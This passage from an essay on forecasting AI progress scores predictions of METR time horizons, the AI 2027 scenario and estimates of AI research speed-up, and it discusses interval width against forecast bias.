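Even a measurement on the right scale would be weak evidence about whether her range of 15 to 40 hours was correct. Suppose METR measured the best system at 33 hours, with a standard error of 0.93 doublings, the same as for Opus 4.6. If nothing else were known, the chance that the true horizon lay within her range would be only 51%. If the measurement were 60 hours, well above her range, the chance would still be 25%. The systematic errors in human task times that ErnestScribbler examined would add further uncertainty.

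The forecast can be scored if the question is about METR's published number, but its interval needs to include the error in that number. Adding 0.93 doublings of test error to Cotra's uncertainty would widen her 60% range from 15–40 hours to about 12–50 hours.

The verdict is different if the forecast is taken to be about work in general. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon on that work was only a few hours, far below the bottom of Cotra's range.

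### Guessing METR's results in advance

METR often takes weeks to measure a new system, so forecasters can try to predict the result from other benchmarks. These forecasts test only how well forecasters can infer the system's current capability, since they don't involve predicting future growth.

In February 2026, an analyst used benchmark scores to forecast METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. He added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, re-estimated the systems' abilities, and then fitted the logarithm of the horizon to ability for eight recent systems. The results matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well, but both systems were in the data used for the fit. He had also polled his followers, whose average guesses were 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6. The method's estimate was close to their guess for Codex and far above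 it for Opus, largely because of Opus's result on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. The analyst suspected that both companies had published their most flattering scores, so he lowered his estimates to about 8.25 hours for Codex and 8.7 hours for Opus.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Refitting with this one extra system lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither system had changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with an estimate of 11 hours. The refit shows how uncertain the benchmark difficulties were.

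METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, as Metavert notes, then revised it to 12 after correcting a mistake in its software. The analyst's forecast of 8.7 hours was 0.74 doublings below the first figure and 0.46 below the second, so the correction alone removed more than a third of the gap. Both gaps are smaller than METR's standard error, so the forecast missed the published number but did not clearly misjudge the system's ability.

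A similar attempt two months later looks more successful. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) fitted aggregate capability scores to METR's horizons and predicted 16 hours for Mythos before METR published a result. The fit was very close for the 14 reasoning systems ($R^2 = 0.977$). METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was 4 hours. This corresponds to a 50% horizon of 16 hours if the success curve has a slope of 1, but 40 hours if the curve is as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6, so the prediction may have been exactly right or too low by more than a factor of two.

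How much progress a forecaster expects can also depend on the choice of benchmark. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 80.9% and 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while METR's estimated time horizon more than doubled between them. Someone forecasting from SWE-bench Verified alone would have expected no progress.

METR ran a broader check of its own measurement intervals in January 2026, when it re-estimated 14 systems on the enlarged task set. The new horizons generally lay within the old intervals, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the two task sets share many tasks and use the same conventions for human times.

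### Scenarios, panels and a research speed-up

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the leaders of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, and its central assumption was fast progress. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared it with results that August. On the scenario's trend, the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by the end of the month, but it was 75%. The scenario also projected an 80% time horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, while the newly measured figure for GPT-5 was 25 minutes. One commenter took this as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve and could not see any system reaching eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

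The scenario's SWE-bench forecast was about seven months too early. Its time horizon forecast was only a few months early, since Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in the spring of 2026. Part of this narrowing may come from METR's new task set, which had lengthened GPT-5's 50% horizon. The gap then widened again. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the scenario called for tasks that take people months by late 2026, well beyond Todd's 30 to 40 hours. However, Mowshowitz judges that the research acceleration METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted.

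A forecaster who scored *AI 2027* in August 2025, April 2026 and November 2026 would have reached three different verdicts. *AI 2027* had task length growing too fast and AI's effect on research growing too slowly, so no single correction to the level or the growth rate would have fixed the forecast.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, missed in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The two quantities differ somewhat, because METR measured the acceleration of progress as a whole and attributed only most of it to AI. But if AI caused more than half of a doubling in pace, its share alone would be a speed-up of over 1.5 times, which is above Greenblatt's range. He missed a change in the growth rate that METR's own team had not expected either.

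Analysts still disagree about why the rate changed. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The answer affects the next forecast, because an acceleration driven by spending would develop differently from one driven by a feedback loop from AI research.

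Panels of forecasters also missed in this period. According to a short analysis on gentic.news, Claude Mythos passed the year-end prediction of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, months early. The analysis attributes the miss to a roughly linear extrapolation from time horizons of 30 to 60 minutes in 2025. If so, the forecasters assumed the wrong shape for the trend. But passing the median early doesn't show that the outcome fell outside the panel's 80% interval. If that interval extended far enough upwards, it contained the outcome, even though the forecast was unlucky or biased. Scoring a panel requires each member's range as well as the median, and a pooled median hides how much the members disagreed.

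### Wider intervals or better centres

Some of these misses would have been less surprising with wider statistical intervals. Cotra's revised guess of 100 hours is above the 99th percentile of her January distribution. With the worked example's standard deviation of 1.70 doublings, the guess would have been at the 89th percentile, and she could have made the same revision without concluding that her original forecast had failed. The February estimates for Opus 4.6 had no intervals, although the error in the target was nearly a full doubling.

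Others blame systematic errors. The forecast for simple scaffolds relied on data from an earlier kind of training, and Greenblatt underestimated AI's contribution to research. Widening the intervals of these forecasts would not have corrected their medians.

If outcomes scatter with a standard deviation of 0.80 doublings but land on average 1.5 doublings above the forecasts, an 80% interval that allows only for the scatter has an average interval score of 8.2 (lower is better). Widening the interval symmetrically by the best amount lowers the score to 5.2, while shifting it up by 1.5 doublings without widening it lowers the score to 2.8. Widening therefore removes a little over half of the increase in the score caused by the bias, and the forecaster doesn't need to know the direction of the bias to do it.

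The direction of error was often unclear in advance, which favours wider intervals. The same method in the same paper produced a forecast that was too high for the best SWE-bench score and one that was too low for simple scaffolds. *AI 2027* looked too fast in one year and in some respects too slow in the next. When a forecaster knows the likely direction of error, as Pimpale and colleagues did, a lopsided interval is the better remedy. They could have given some weight to a second trend in which reasoning systems improve faster, which would have raised the median and extended the upper side of the interval.

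### Intervals too wide to use

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when AI systems would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They had scores for only eight systems, so the wide interval probably reflected the real uncertainty. But a developer that needs a year to prepare protections would have to start immediately if the lower limit were right, and could wait until 2032 if the upper limit were right.

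A forecast's full distribution is more useful than the endpoints of its interval. Suppose protections are justified if the chance of a 96-hour horizon within a year exceeds 10%. In the worked example, the wide forecast gives a 12% chance and the narrow one gives 0.6%, so only the wide forecast justifies protections, even though its interval looks vague.

Widening the forecast interval too much removes this advantage. With the same median of 24 hours but a standard deviation of 5 doublings, the chance of exceeding 96 hours is 34% and the chance of exceeding 1,000 hours is 14%, so the developer would have to prepare for both. The forecast also gives a 34% chance that the best system will have a horizon below 6 hours, half of what METR had already measured for Opus 4.6.
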